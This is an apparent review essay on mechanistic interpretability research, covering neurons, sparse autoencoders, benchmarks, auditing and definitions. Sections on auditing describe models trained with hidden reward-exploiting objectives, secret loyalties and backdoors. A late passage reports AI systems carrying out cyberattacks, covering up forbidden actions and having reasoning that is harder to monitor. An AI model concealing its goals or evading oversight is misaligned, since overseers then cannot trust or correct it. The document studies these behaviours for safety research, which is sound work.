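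Weight-sparse training gives good explanations of the models it produces, but those models are impractical to deploy because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and co-authors did not know how to keep larger sparse models interpretable. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one so that the first could help explain the second, but that work was preliminary.

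### The return to single neurons

Sharkey and colleagues rejected neurons as the basic units because so many respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that feedforward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder latents do. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, which is close to the number of latents in the earlier Pythia-70M circuit. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state. Using neurons also avoids the need to train a dictionary.

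Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) made a much broader claim. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, which introduced superposition to many researchers, but now thinks that paper's interpretation of the evidence was wrong. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

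Many neurons that look polysemantic have, on this account, grown offshoots. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In current designs a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two can mean different things.)

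The 90% figure is hard to interpret. It comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it changes depending on how many weak activations one counts and what one treats as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines. Whether that is one thing or two depends on what counts as a feature, which researchers have long disputed. People are also good at finding a theme in almost any set of examples.

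*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's paper, offers stronger evidence because it tests predictions. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward blocks, called experts. AI agents wrote descriptions of the model's neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles text that activates the neuron. In a harder test, simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, although only where the neuron was strongly active.

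They also set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Under an early scaling law, in which loss is proportional to training compute to the power of −0.05, that increase is equivalent to training with about 56% of the compute. Laws that include a minimum possible loss would give a lower figure. Reconstructing one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder hurt performance far more, though the models and tests differ too much for a close comparison.

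inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each had to keep on each token to limit the rise to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
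| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The original figure of 7.8% also didn't include an expert that is always on. With that expert counted, Tigges and colleagues kept a share of about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens.

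In November, Anthropic published a more limited defence of neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of only what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

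They read these outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at a middle layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and propose a version that discards the worst of these positions. The 1% figure may therefore change somewhat with a better lens.

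Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This fits the results on scale. Neurons may well be readable one at a time, which would remove the main reason for training dictionaries, but a person still can't follow an explanation with 286,000 parts for one token. There is also little evidence about unusual inputs, and a small average rise in loss could include large errors on rare prompts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers wanted interpretability largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for those companies' unpublished architectures.

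### Benchmarks for methods

In April 2025, Aaron Mueller and co-authors released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which addressed the complaint that every study used its own test. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can find the circuit for a task, and the other tests whether it can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carry in addition. The tasks include the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

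The benchmark gives two scores over a range of circuit sizes, because the best faithfulness depends on the aim. For example, if the full model's margin in favour of the right answer is 4 and an empty circuit's is 0, then small, medium and large circuits with margins of 2, 5 and 4 have faithfulness of 0.5, 1.25 and 1. The medium circuit is better than the large one if the aim is to find parts that help with the task. The large one is better if the aim is to reproduce the model, because the medium circuit has probably left out parts that work against the right answer. One score is based on faithfulness itself, which averages 0.92 in this example, and the other on its distance from 1, which averages 0.25.

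In the circuit track, gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which connections to keep performed best. In the variable track, distributed alignment search performed best, and autoencoder latents did no better than neurons. The latter finding counted against autoencoders in 2025, but it looks less surprising after the neuron studies of 2026.

The benchmark's organisers used it for a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop later in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and improved on earlier scores partly by combining several methods. The only team in the variable track made gains by allowing nonlinear representations. SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and co-authors, applies eight measures to more than 200 trained autoencoders. Improvements on the usual measures, reconstruction error and sparsity, did not reliably lead to better results on practical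 tasks.

Researchers can now compare methods on equal terms, which they could not do in 2024. But a circuit can score well on both tracks even if no one can say what it computes, and most of the tasks have a neat structure that the researchers knew beforehand. Barez and colleagues still list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

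Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and co-authors ran the most thorough comparison for classification in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025). They used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and made the task harder in four ways that might favour autoencoders: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For each dataset, they used a selection procedure to choose the best of several ordinary classifiers, then repeated it with probes on autoencoder latents among the options to see whether latents added anything the ordinary methods lacked. Including the latent probes did not consistently improve performance, although they did better on some individual datasets.

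The design matters because a researcher who looked only for datasets where latents do better would have found some. Kantamneni and co-authors also tried tasks where autoencoders seemed to have a natural advantage, such as spotting bad labels and misleading correlations, and got similar results with simpler tools.

A month later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own negative results. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and co-authors wanted to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. A linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect. A probe on a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data well, and a probe on a small set of latents fitted the data but generalized worse than the linear probe. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders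 but kept them as a tool.

*AxBench* (January 2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and co-authors, found the same pattern for steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the model's internals, and autoencoders were not competitive.

Two replies narrowed these conclusions. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued that earlier studies had chosen the wrong latents, because the latents that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that push the model to write about it. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labels. This doesn't settle how steering compares with prompting.

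Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and co-authors accepted the negative results for concepts a researcher already has in mind. If someone can label examples of harmful requests, a probe can learn directly from the labels, and an autoencoder only hinders it. They recommended autoencoders for discovering concepts nobody has thought to label. In an earlier study, Movva, Peng and co-authors had used autoencoders to propose explanations for patterns in text, such as which headlines attract clicks. This produced about twice as many statistically significant explanations as methods based on language models alone.

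*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies the same test to neurons in open models. It selects neurons by their descriptions and outputs, then uses them to detect harmful text without labels. The neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore useful when labels are missing, which is roughly the use that Peng and co-authors proposed for autoencoders.

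### Looking for hidden objectives

Auditing is a better test of discovery because the auditor does not know what to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and co-authors at Anthropic trained a model to aim for high scores from a reward model (a program that grades answers during training), even by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these mistakes, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit some of the mistakes, and it exploited others that appeared only in the documents. The model did not reveal its aim when asked.

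Four teams had three days to find a model's objective, which they knew nothing about. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it, using autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing it, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

This was the field's best demonstration that access to a model's internals could help an auditor, but the successful teams could also search the training data, which described the mistakes outright. That weakens the evidence for interpretability, because the result does not separate the contribution of the weights from that of the data. One team's failure is also very little evidence about chat access in general.

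Automated auditors have since made larger tests possible. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench* (February 2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and co-authors, provided 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the auditing agent, but it did best with tools that generated varied prompts and used only the model's answers. Several tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help once the agent had to decide when to use them and how to read the results.

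The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how hard it is to find. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. The model in the 2025 game learned from documents, so it may have been relatively easy to audit.

Auditors who also have the original version of a model can compare the two. Shone and Dunlap compared a base model with versions that further training had given backdoors or broadly harmful behaviour, and looked for neurons that had changed. This helped an auditor find the trained behaviour from the weights. Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the removal methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead, which a test of the models' answers alone could have missed.

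### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

The mixed results led some of the field's best-known researchers to change their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main aim. The team would now choose problems that seem important for making very capable AI safe, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for goals that nobody can test yet. For example, a team that wants to catch deception in future models might measure how well a method detects planted lies in current ones. The DeepMind team would also try simple methods first and use complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

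*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Lindsey's team suppressed this awareness by adding vectors to the model's activations, then observed its behaviour. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognizes a test. In a talk summarized as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stressed that simple steering had worked better in this work than more complex methods.

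One argument for the change is that proxy tasks give researchers faster feedback. Someone trying to improve a dictionary's reconstruction error can work for years before learning that a linear probe works better, while a proxy task would show this within weeks. Another argument is that dangerous models may arrive soon, in which case a partial method that works now is more useful than a complete one that comes too late.

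Leo Gao replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, citing the weight-sparse circuits as evidence of steady progress. Gao argued that understanding why something works makes it much easier to tell when it will stop working. A probe that detects lies in today's models may fail on a later one, and researchers couldn't predict that failure from its accuracy on old examples. Someone who knew how the model produces lies would be more likely to notice the change. Gao also argued that ambitious work has its own feedback, since researchers can measure whether a circuit is small and whether the model still works with everything else removed.

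Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a related argument in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like a highly accurate brain scan for AI before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Such a scan could reveal problems that nobody had thought to build a detector for.

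Both sides face difficulties. Proxy tasks can mislead when they differ from the goal in a way that matters, and lies planted in a model may be quite unlike those a capable model tells on its own. The ambitious side has yet to show that its explanations can cover a large model in time to be useful, and the evidence since 2025 gives little reason to expect this by 2027. It has enough people to keep trying, though. *Reverse engineering*, a page in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, including Sharkey, Mueller, Geiger, Olah and Gao.

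Anthropic's interpretability team had been the leading example of the ambitious approach. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that it too had shifted over the previous year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift more to changes in models than to disappointing methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, people who only read a model's text will miss more of its thinking, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent.

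Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team has recently spent much of its effort investigating such incidents, often to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. These cases have no known answer to check against, unlike the auditing games, so it is harder to tell when an investigation has found the true cause. The team still does basic research on how models think and how training generalizes, but decomposing a whole model into understandable parts is no longer its primary focus.

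## How the reviews define "mechanistic"

Some of the researchers who set out to reverse engineer neural networks now rely mostly on probes and steering. Whether they are still doing mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word:

| Use | What counts as mechanistic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Tests of inputs and outputs alone; correlations between activations and inputs |
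| Broad technical | Any study of a model's activations or weights | Tests of inputs and outputs alone |
| Narrow cultural | Work from one research community | The same methods in other people's hands |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Nothing within interpretability |

In the narrow technical sense, a causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). The researcher has to find it among the network's intermediate activations, so changing the prompt and watching the answer is not enough. Some causal abstraction researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Few people had adopted it by 2024, and it would exclude most of the field's early work.

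In the narrow cultural sense of "mechanistic", whether a paper qualifies depends on who wrote it, so two teams could run the same experiment and only one would be doing mechanistic interpretability. In their history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered research through that community or through AI alignment.

### How two communities came to study the same models

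Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when machine learning research was mostly about images. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at a major machine learning conference that year cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Several studies had cast doubt on these maps, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished circuit analysis from saliency mapping.

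The contrast made little sense for language models. Language researchers had been publishing studies of neural networks' internals since at least 2016, and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. They occasionally borrowed saliency maps, but mostly used probes, attention patterns and studies of single neurons, sometimes with causal interventions. When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they joined an existing field with much the same goals.

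Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication in case it helped companies build more capable AI. Many language researchers did not know that this community existed. When its papers began to appear at conferences, several complained publicly that it was reinventing their methods.

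Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic but did not class the paper it credited that way. Popular tutorials that start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022 have a more serious omission. They leave out language researchers' earlier finding that, without proper controls, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

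By 2024 many language researchers had adopted the label themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders wanted to pay for it. Some differences remained, such as the language researchers' greater interest in linguistics and formal language theory.

This history comes from two language researchers, and much of their evidence for the friction comes from social media posts, though they also discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, gives a more harmonious account, in which scattered research communities increasingly came together under one name. It traces the field back to Geoffrey Hinton's demonstration in the 1980s that small networks could learn interpretable features, over 30 years before the field got its name.

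### What each review requires

Bereska and Gavves define the field by contrasting it with three other approaches. Behavioural work compares inputs with outputs. Attributional work uses gradients to trace a prediction back to parts of the input. Concept-based work starts from high-level ideas, such as honesty, and searches the model's activations for them. Mechanistic work starts from the model's components and builds up to an account of the computation, ideally one as explicit as pseudocode. Bereska and Gavves compare the move from the outside of the model to the inside with psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience.

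They add that the mechanistic approach stands out mainly for its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and its concern with AI safety. Both are aims of the researchers, so by this test Google DeepMind's team moved away from the field when it gave up complete reverse engineering, even where its experiments stayed the same. The safety motive is also a poor boundary because someone who reverse engineers a chess program out of curiosity uses the same methods and learns the same kind of thing. Barez and colleagues list curiosity and scientific discovery as good reasons to do the work.

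In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues divided interpretability by the question researchers ask. Some researchers aim to build models that are easy to interpret from the start, such as small decision trees. Others ask why a model made a particular decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ask how a model solves a general class of problems, so Sharkey and colleagues define the field as work on "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". They assume that a network generalizes because it reuses the same computation on many inputs.

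This definition covers concept-based work, which Bereska and Gavves treat as a separate approach, but it fits Anthropic's circuit tracing awkwardly. Circuit tracing produces graphs that each explain one output on one prompt. Such a graph answers the question about a particular decision, yet almost everyone calls the method mechanistic. A defender of the definition could reply that the latents in the graph recur across many prompts, but that would make the graph mechanistic because of its parts, regardless of the question the researcher asked.

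Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation:

- **Model-level:** it explains the neural network itself. Software that picks the next token, calls tools or runs several models together belongs to the wider system.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the model. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause, but there is no aether.
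- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives each step from cause to effect without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" is a law. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more and move further apart.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is what Wang and colleagues measured for the Mary and John circuit. It is explanatorily faithful if it also matches the model's activations at each layer. For instance, the network that adds hours on a clock works with angles. A description in which it adds the numbers and then subtracts 12 gives the same outputs but does not match the activations.

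The four conditions rule out bad explanations, but an explanation that meets them is not necessarily good. A printout of every multiplication that a network performs on one input seems to meet them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such a trace is always available but rarely helpful, because it is neither short nor illuminating. The conditions also provide no way to choose between rival explanations, such as the conflicting accounts of how small networks learn group operations.

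Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore list further qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. One, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is that it should be hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

hv(E) = log(probability of the data given E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Suppose an explanation gives the observed data a probability of 1/4 and takes 10 bits to write down. With logarithms to base 2, it scores −2 − 10 = −12. Adding a special exception raises the probability to 1/2 but takes another 5 bits, so the score falls to −1 − 15 = −16, and the exception is not worth having. The formula is harder to use on a real circuit, because researchers would first have to agree on how to measure its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves name a clear definition of simplicity as a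 task for future research.

Barez and colleagues require only that a study engage with a model's internals and make causal claims based on interventions. Their survey does not apply these criteria consistently. Its formal definition refers to examining internal computations in relation to behaviour but does not mention causes, so it is close to the broad technical use. The survey also has a chapter on tracing behaviour back to training data, which they say meets neither criterion. They include it because researchers increasingly combine this kind of method with mechanistic ones.

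### Five test cases

The table applies the definitions to five common kinds of work. Verdicts in italics extend a definition to a case that its source paper does not directly settle. The table omits the cultural uses of "mechanistic" because the narrow one depends on who did the work and the broad one would include all five kinds.

| Case | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Bereska and Gavves | Sharkey and colleagues | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Barez and colleagues |
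|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No | *Yes* | No, concept-based | Yes | *No* | Not on its own |
| Steering vector | *Partly* | *Yes* | No, concept-based | *Yes* | *No* | Yes |
| SHAP scores | *No* | *No* | No, behavioural | No | *No* | No |
| Induction-head circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | *Yes* | *Only if it leaves no gaps* | Yes |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | *No* | *No* | *No* | *No* | No, system-level | *No* |

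The reviews disagree most about **probes**. Sharkey and colleagues include them because a probe can find a direction that carries the same information across many inputs. The narrower definitions exclude them because the model may not use that information. (Bereska and Gavves are not quite consistent, since they also list probes among mechanistic methods.) Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to have a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove it. Linear probes could then tell almost perfectly whether the backdoor was about to activate, which could make them a useful alarm, but they did not explain the backdoor or remove it.

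The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three criteria that make this disagreement testable. If a probe can read toxicity from a model's activations, the *information* is there. If erasing that information makes the model worse at refusing toxic requests, the model also *uses* it. The third criterion is that the model can be made to *misrepresent* an input, for example by copying the toxicity signal into its activations on a harmless request and getting a refusal. An ordinary probe meets only the first criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require all three before they call a pattern of activations a representation.

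Steering is a causal intervention, which is enough for Barez and colleagues to count it as mechanistic. It does not show the steps between the added vector and the changed output, so it does not meet the demand for an explanation without gaps. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that changing a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than identifying its mechanism, so meeting their criteria does not establish how much a method explains.

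**SHAP** falls outside every definition in the table, although it involves a kind of experiment. It scores each word by adding the words to the input in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes. For example, a model might rate how positive a text is at 0 when it is empty, 3 for "good", −1 for "not" and −2 for "not good". "Good" adds 3 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, for an average of 1. "Not" adds −1 or −5, for an average of −3. These scores add up to the model's rating of −2, but they don't show how the model combines the two words. Attribution is harder to exclude when researchers apply it to neurons or attention heads instead of words. By 2024 the mechanistic community was using gradient attribution, the kind of method that Olah had coined the term to avoid.

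The induction-head circuit is the field's standard example of a mechanism, but it doesn't meet the stricter, end-to-end definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a full account would also have to explain how the model recognizes "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B". Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a chain without gaps, which seems to exclude the circuit too. They probably don't intend this, because they say their definition follows earlier work that includes the main paper on induction heads. It would be more workable to let an explanation cover part of a computation, as long as it is clear where that part begins and ends.

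Every definition in the table excludes **written reasoning**, but this boundary is less natural than their agreement suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude it because it belongs to the system rather than the network, though they concede that the field's focus on networks is a historical accident. People deal with whole systems, and if a model writes a plan, uses a search engine and then revises the plan, explaining how the network chose each token could miss why the system acted as it did. A researcher could also run a causal experiment on the system by editing one step of the written plan and rerunning the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a new field could take up such work.

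### Whether unclear concepts affect results

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the search for the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, with scientific understanding as its main aim. They argue that unclear concepts affect which experiments researchers run and what they conclude.

Their best example is the search for beliefs. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the probes and found that they often relied on features that correlated with truth only in the training data. They also argued that a piece of information is a belief only if the system uses it. Partly in response, Samuel Marks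 and Max Tegmark built better datasets and added interventions. They shifted activations along the directions their probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

Here an argument about a concept led to a better experiment. But checking a probe on new data is ordinary good practice, and the survey of BERT had already asked in 2020 whether models use the information that probes find. The example shows that philosophers can help, but it is weaker evidence that the field needed them. Williams and colleagues consider the objection that interpretability researchers could do this thinking themselves. They reply that doing it well takes training, and that people with no technical work to finish may find it easier to question assumptions.

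Deception is a harder case because there is less agreement about what to look for. On a standard philosophical account, deceiving someone means causing a false belief on purpose. A deception detector would therefore have to find something like an intention, because one that only checked for false statements would also flag jokes, fiction and honest mistakes. Even with a perfect detector, developers would have to choose what to remove. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information: one hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another protects people's home addresses, and the last withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Removing all three would make the model worse.

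Williams and colleagues also object to two assumptions in the reviews. The first is that a network has a single correct decomposition. They think the right way to divide a network depends on the purpose, just as biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the real level. This would soften the dispute over whether to use neurons or autoencoder latents, though one may still work better for a given purpose. The second assumption is that behavioural and mechanistic work are rivals. A model's mistakes are evidence about its algorithm, and Wang and colleagues used them this way when they tested the Mary and John circuit by repeating both names.

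Even so, confused concepts can be useful. Researchers found curve detectors and induction heads without agreeing on what a feature is, and Olah's loosely defined term helped start a productive line of research.

Confusion over the word "mechanistic" can be harmless during exploration but mislead someone who has to act on the result. If a company says it has a mechanistic monitor for deception, a regulator needs to know whether the monitor is a probe that worked on past examples or a test of something the model uses when it deceives, because the word covers both. Barez and colleagues state, for each method, what it assumes about the model and how strong a claim it can support. This would help the regulator more than an agreed definition of the field.

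## Which methods and claims the reviews share

Comparing by method works for six of the seven reviews. Mueller and co-authors also cover probes, patching and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but they sorted studies by the part of the network each one examines, so a list of methods doesn't fit their survey well.

In the table, "heading" means that a section or paragraph heading names the method or its family. "Text" means that the authors discuss or mention the method elsewhere, and a dash means only that no heading names it.

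| Method | Bereska and Gavves | Ferrando and colleagues | Rai and colleagues | Sharkey and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Logit lens | Heading | Heading | Heading | Text | Heading | Heading |
| Direct logit attribution | – | Heading | Text | – | – | – |
| Activation patching | Heading | Heading | Heading | Text | Heading | Heading |
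| Automated circuit discovery | Text | Text | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Sparse autoencoders | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Steering | Text | Heading | Heading | Text | Heading | Heading |
| Automated description of features | Text | Heading | Text | Text | – | Heading |
| Training-data attribution | Text | Heading | – | Text | – | Heading |

Six methods appear in all six reviews: probing, the logit lens, activation patching, automated circuit discovery, SAEs and steering.

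Ferrando and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both describe direct logit attribution, but under different names. Rai and colleagues present it as applying the logit lens to the output of a single attention or feedforward block to see what that block contributes to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both set out the sum over components that makes the method possible.

The reviews differ more on training-data attribution, the search for the training examples behind an output. Ferrando and colleagues give it a paragraph, and Barez and colleagues give it about nine pages. Bereska and Gavves cite a 2023 study of influence functions by Roger Grosse and co-authors, but they list it under "exemplar methods", which they define as finding real inputs that strongly activate a neuron or layer. Influence functions instead estimate how the model would have changed if a training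 example had counted for more or less. The other two reviews classify the study as training-data attribution.

### What faded and what arrived

Bereska and Gavves list feature visualization, which generates an input that strongly activates a neuron, first in their table of methods. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has no heading for it, though its history of the field mentions early visualization studies of image networks. The likely reason is that research moved from images to text. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the neuron responds more strongly, but it can't change a token slightly, because there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". Ferrando and colleagues explain that researchers studying language models have instead picked strongly activating examples from existing text. They add that others have recently used the idea of maximally activating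 inputs to write prompts that make a model misbehave.

Coverage of causal abstraction shrank for a different reason. Bereska and Gavves gave it a subsection, but Barez and colleagues, who call it "arguably mechanistic", do not cover it in depth because it needs a theoretical framework of its own. It is still relevant, since distributed alignment search, which came out of this work, did best at finding variables in the 2025 benchmark.

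Bereska and Gavves describe transcoders in one sentence, as another way to get interpretable features. Barez and colleagues cover transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders in separate sections, then compare them with SAEs.

Language models trained to describe activations are another addition. The three reviews that first appeared in 2024 include Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an unmodified model and relies on a well-chosen prompt. Barez and colleagues also cover LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model to put activations into words. Fine-tuning makes the choice of prompt less important, but it means that, as with probes, the trained model might base a plausible description on its own knowledge instead of on the activation. Their survey therefore includes procedures for validating models' self-reports.

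The more recent reviews also give more space to evaluation. Rai and colleagues cover benchmarks in one paragraph near the end of their 2025 revision. In the 2026 survey, a framework for evaluating claims fills about eight pages of the 13-page chapter on circuits.

### Four claims that most of them make

| Claim | Bereska and Gavves | Ferrando and colleagues | Rai and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
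|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation needs a causal check | Probing covers "how information is encoded rather than how it is used" | Accurate probes "do not provide evidence that the model is using the encoded information" | Probes show "a correlation, not a causal relation" | Ordinary probes find only "what information is decodable from the activations" |
| "Feature" has no agreed definition | The notion is "central yet elusive" | There is "no universally agreed-upon definition" | – | Basic terms are "not used clearly and consistently across the literature" |
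| Researchers validate explanations too little | SAEs are hard to evaluate for "lack of ground-truth interpretable features" | GPT-4's descriptions of neurons show "a lack of faithfulness" | Studies use "various ad hoc evaluation approaches" | Methods often rest on "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing" |
| Results come mostly from small models or narrow tasks | Extending full circuit analysis to broad behaviours in large models "remains challenging" | Critics object to "the limited scope of identified circuits" | "the majority of studies still investigate smaller LMs" | Mechanistic analyses "can scale poorly" |

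Sharkey and colleagues also make all four claims. Zhang and colleagues apply the first claim when they advise using interventions to confirm the parts found with gradients.

The claim about causal checks is the safest because it is a point of logic. Ferrando and colleagues also describe a check that takes less work, called a control task, and Barez and colleagues give it a section. The researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe scores 92% on the real property and 85% on the arbitrary labels, much of its success may come from the probe's ability to memorise. A large gap between the scores would be better evidence that the activations encode the property, but it would not show that the model uses that information.

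The reviews agree that defining a feature is a problem, but they don't share a definition. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input, without a caveat. Ferrando and colleagues use much the same definition but note Chris Olah's argument that it should also cover properties people cannot interpret. Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent. They say that a concept need not have a natural human description, and their formal definition of a feature refers to any concept, but the surrounding text limits features to human-interpretable ones. This matters for safety work because someone who lists only the features people can understand could miss one that affects the model's behaviour.

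The complaint about small models is easy to check against the list of circuits that Rai and colleagues compiled. Of its seven entries, six come from toy models, Pythia-70M or GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. The seventh, on arithmetic, comes from Llama 3 8B. (They mention separately a study of how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions.)

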